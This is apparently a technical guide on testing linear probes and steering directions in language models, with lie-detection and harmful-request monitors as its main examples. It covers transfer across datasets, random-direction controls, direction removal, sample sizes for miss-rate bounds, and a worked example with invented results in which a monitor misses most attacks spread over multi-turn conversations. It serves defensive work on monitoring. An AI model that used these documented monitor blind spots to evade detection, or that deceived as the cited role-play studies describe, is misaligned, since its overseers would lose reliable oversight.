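The probe fit on short prompts works on long documents but ranks conversations in the wrong order. Its average on these two unfamiliar datasets is 0.65, which is not close to its score on either. A probe fit and tested on conversations scores 0.93, so the hidden states contain the information and refitting could help. If that score were also near 0.5, a linear probe at this layer would probably be the wrong tool. The last row shows that one probe can serve all three uses.

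Cells where the fit and test data come from the same distribution need held-out test examples, or their scores will be too high. Every row should also use the same number of fit examples. Otherwise, one probe may transfer better than another only because it was fit on more data.

An AUROC of 0.5 isn't always the right baseline for a column. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions on a dataset of lies in which a model denies having hazardous knowledge. The middle 95% had AUROCs as high as 0.926, because a direction can do well on this dataset just by detecting denials. A direction that scores 0.91 there may not track lying at all. Adding a row for random directions shows this.

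Counting how often a probe's signal reverses on a new dataset, scoring below 0.5, is also useful. When Al Zami and colleagues fit ordinary probes on each of six datasets and tested them on the other five, this happened in 6 of the 30 transfers.

### Does the similarity of two directions predict transfer?

A developer might hope to skip some of these tests by comparing the weights of two probes. The usual measure is the plain cosine,

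cos(a, b) = aᵀb / √( aᵀa · bᵀb )

where a holds the weights of the probe to be transferred and b those of a probe fit on the target data. This treats every direction in the hidden states as equally important, although the states vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. The covariance-weighted cosine, also called the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, takes this into account:

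cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √( aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the target's hidden states. Since aᵀΣb is the covariance between the two probes' scores, the weighted cosine is the correlation between those scores on the target data.

The two measures can have opposite signs. Suppose the hidden state consists of two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the probes have weights a = (1, 10) and b = (1, −10). The plain cosine is −0.98, which makes the probes look like opposites. The weighted cosine is +0.98, because the number on which they disagree barely varies and so has little effect on either probe's score.

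In their work on kinds of truth, Ying and colleagues compared the two measures across pairs of datasets on Llama-3.3-70B. A linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the comparison to three models, several layers and 24 datasets, some of them unrelated to truth. R² for the weighted cosine was above 0.93 in every setting, while R² for the plain cosine fell as low as 0.06.

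They also explain why the relation is so close to a straight line. Let s be the gap between the average scores of the two classes on the target data, divided by the standard deviation within each class. If the classes are equally common and the scores follow bell curves,

AUROC = Φ( s / √2 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the target's own probe also separates the classes almost perfectly,

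cos_Σ ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

Both formulas give S-shaped curves, similar enough that plotting the AUROC against the cosine gives a nearly straight line. At s = 0, 1 and 2, the AUROC is 0.5, 0.76 and 0.92, and the cosine is 0, 0.45 and 0.71. The AUROC is therefore roughly 0.5 + 0.56 cos_Σ, except near the top. The line fits less well when one class is much rarer than the other, and when b is a difference of means (R² fell to 0.79).

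Al Zami and colleagues retested the idea in November 2026. They built lie-detecting directions from a model's role-played answers to ten families of questions and tested them on five kinds of lie. The weighted cosine again predicted AUROC better than the plain cosine (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), but less closely than before.

They also point out a problem with calling the weighted cosine a prediction of transfer. If a probe is near-perfect on the target data, its scores nearly match the labels, so the weighted cosine is close to the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels. That correlation already measures how well the transferred probe works. In a separate analysis of ordinary probes, it fit the transfer results better (R² of 0.93) than the weighted cosine (0.82) or the plain cosine (0.19).

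Computing the weighted cosine also requires labelled target data to fit b, and with those labels the developer could measure the AUROC directly. The weighted cosine is useful for understanding a transfer table, but it doesn't replace the test. A low plain cosine is poor evidence that a probe will fail to transfer.

### Adding a direction, and adding a random one

A steering vector needs to pass a causal test, unlike a probe used only to raise alarms. The test needs a control, because pushing a hidden state in any direction can change what the model writes.

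The usual control for a steering vector is a random vector of equal length, added at the same layer and tokens. Ravulapalli and colleagues used one when they tried to correct their models' wrong answers. When the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the hidden state from the model's answer towards the probe's. They also pushed it towards the true answer to see how much a perfect probe could achieve.

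| Model | Errors corrected by following the probe | By a random vector | By following the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 10% | 2% | 18% |

The probe's direction did much better than chance on all three models. For DeepSeek-Coder, even steering by the true answer corrected few errors, so the developer should change the layer or the steering method before trying to improve the probe. Side effects should also be compared with a control. Across eight models, steering by the probe made 3% to 36% of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 4% to 29% for random vectors.

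One or two random vectors are not enough to establish a small effect. If the tested vector were no better than a random one, it would have a larger effect than all n random vectors with probability 1/(n + 1). That is one in three with two random vectors and one in 20 with 19.

A direction that detects a behavior well may not work well for steering it. Al Zami and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B 27 role-play scenarios in which it had a reason to hide a fact, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it disclosed the fact. Adding a direction built from deceptive and honest characters lowered the average score from 0.48 to 0.20, while two random vectors changed it by at most 0.04. Adding the direction of a standard lie-detection probe changed the average by −0.09 (95% interval −0.22 to +0.04), so it may have had no effect.

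The most general direction may not be the best for steering. Ying and colleagues found a direction that separated true from false statements in every domain they tried. When they steered Llama-8B with it on factual questions, the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one fell by about 7%. Steering with domain-specific directions raised those odds by about 5% on average. Both effects are small, and directions fit on facts may have an advantage on factual questions.

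### Removing a direction

Even a successful steering test with random controls doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. A strong enough push along a direction that is merely correlated with the behaviour may change it, or may work through a pathway that natural states never activate. To test whether the model relies on the direction, a developer can remove it from the hidden state:

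h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

where v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. If the behaviour then becomes weaker, the removed part contained something the model was using.

A proposed necessity check tests whether a behaviour depends on a particular direction. It starts with a difference-of-means vector and computes a second version after removing the largest source of variation within the two classes, which may be something irrelevant such as style. If the cosine similarity between the two versions is at least 0.80, the check uses the original; otherwise, it uses the corrected one. It then removes the chosen direction at every token and measures how often the behaviour occurs. The direction passes if the 95% confidence interval for the change in that rate lies entirely on the expected side of zero.

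In trials on refusal and sycophancy in four model families, the check found a usable direction in 17 of 22 cases and raised an alarm in the other five. On Gemma-2, removing the plain difference of means increased refusals by 3 percentage points, while removing the corrected version reduced them by 17 points.

The 0.80 cutoff came from the same 22 cases it was tested on, so 17 of 22 is not a success rate for new models. A failed removal test is also ambiguous. Later layers may rebuild the information from other parts of the hidden state, so the behaviour can survive even if the model was using the direction. The check is most useful for someone who plans to suppress a behaviour by removing a direction, because it tests that intervention directly.

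Tests that remove a direction also need a fair control. In a hidden state with 4,000 numbers, a random direction typically accounts for only about 1.6% of the state's length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A better control subtracts a random vector with the same length as the part removed in the real test.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a probe catches all of n independent harmful cases. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

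p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 cases and no misses, the bound is just under 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no misses. One miss in 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and getting it back to 1% takes about 470 cases in total, with no further misses.

A test that requires no misses in 300 cases can easily reject a good probe. A probe with a true miss rate of 0.5%, well within a 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. Collecting more cases and allowing a few misses gives a good probe a better chance.

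The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, but harmless cases are much easier to find than attacks. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, finding 300 natural attacks means searching about three million requests. If the developer constructs the attacks instead, the bound covers only attacks of that kind.

The cases also have to be independent. Thirty conversations with 100 tokens each contain 3,000 tokens, but if a probe misses one token in a conversation, it will probably miss the others too. If the average correlation between tokens in the same conversation is ρ and each conversation has m tokens, the effective number of cases is about

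n_eff = (number of tokens) / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 tokens count as about 59 independent cases. With ρ = 1, they count as 30, and finding no misses would only put an upper bound of 9.5% on the miss rate. Mahato and Ren therefore recommend putting each robot run entirely in either the fit data or the test data, and resampling whole runs when computing confidence intervals.

Separate prompts can be near-duplicates too. Tehabsim and colleagues found that 500 published attacks shared one underlying request and differed mainly in a string of text at the end. They built 850 attacks of the same type with different requests. Their main detector caught almost the same share of both sets on all four models, but they could not have known that from the original 500 alone.

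Setting a threshold also takes more data than one might expect. If it is set for a 1% false-alarm rate using 1,000 harmless prompts, only ten score above it, so the true rate can easily be a third higher or lower than 1% by chance. With 10,000 prompts, 100 score above it, and the typical error falls to about a tenth of the target rate.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer has fit a probe for harmful requests on short prompts and now wants to use it on long inputs, including long conversations. It scores each input by its highest average over a short window, so dilution is not a concern. The developer will accept a miss rate of up to 10% and a false-alarm rate of up to 2%. They freeze the probe and its threshold and run three tests, each with 300 independent attacks and 3,000 harmless inputs. The results below are invented:

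| Test | AUROC | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New short prompts | 0.999 | 6 (2%) | 30 (1%) |
| Long documents, one message | 0.998 | 1 (0.3%) | 240 (8%) |
| Short conversations, many turns | 0.80 | 213 (71%) | 120 (4%) |

**Accept** the probe for short prompts. Both error rates are well within the limits, even after allowing for chance.

The developer **moves the threshold** for long documents. The ranking is still excellent, but at the old threshold the probe flags four times as many harmless documents as the developer can accept. They collect another 10,000 harmless documents, set a threshold that flags 1% of them, and test it on new cases. The probe now misses 12 of 300 attacks and flags 30 of 3,000 harmless documents. The 95% upper bounds on these two error rates are about 6.4% and 1.4%, so the developer can use the probe on long documents with this threshold.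 They keep the old threshold for short prompts.

The developer **refits** the probe for conversations, if possible, because no threshold would meet both limits. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, catching 90% of the attacks would mean flagging more than half of the harmless conversations. The developer labels several hundred conversations, adds some to the fit data and tests the new probe on the rest. If it ranks them well, they set a new threshold and repeat all three tests, because refitting may have made the probe worse on short prompts. They also add a fourth test with long conversations, which combine both changes.

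If the refitted probe still fails, or if the developer can't get enough labelled conversations, they should restrict the original probe to single messages, which it can still handle whether they are short or long.

If the product has to support conversations anyway, the developer should **send every conversation to a slower judge**, such as a language model that reads the whole conversation, whatever score the probe gives. Sending only those with uncertain scores, as Gemini's developers did, would let through the many attacks that this probe scores as clearly harmless. The judge has to pass the same tests, including the one with long conversations. If it fails too, the developer should not offer conversations until a monitor passes.
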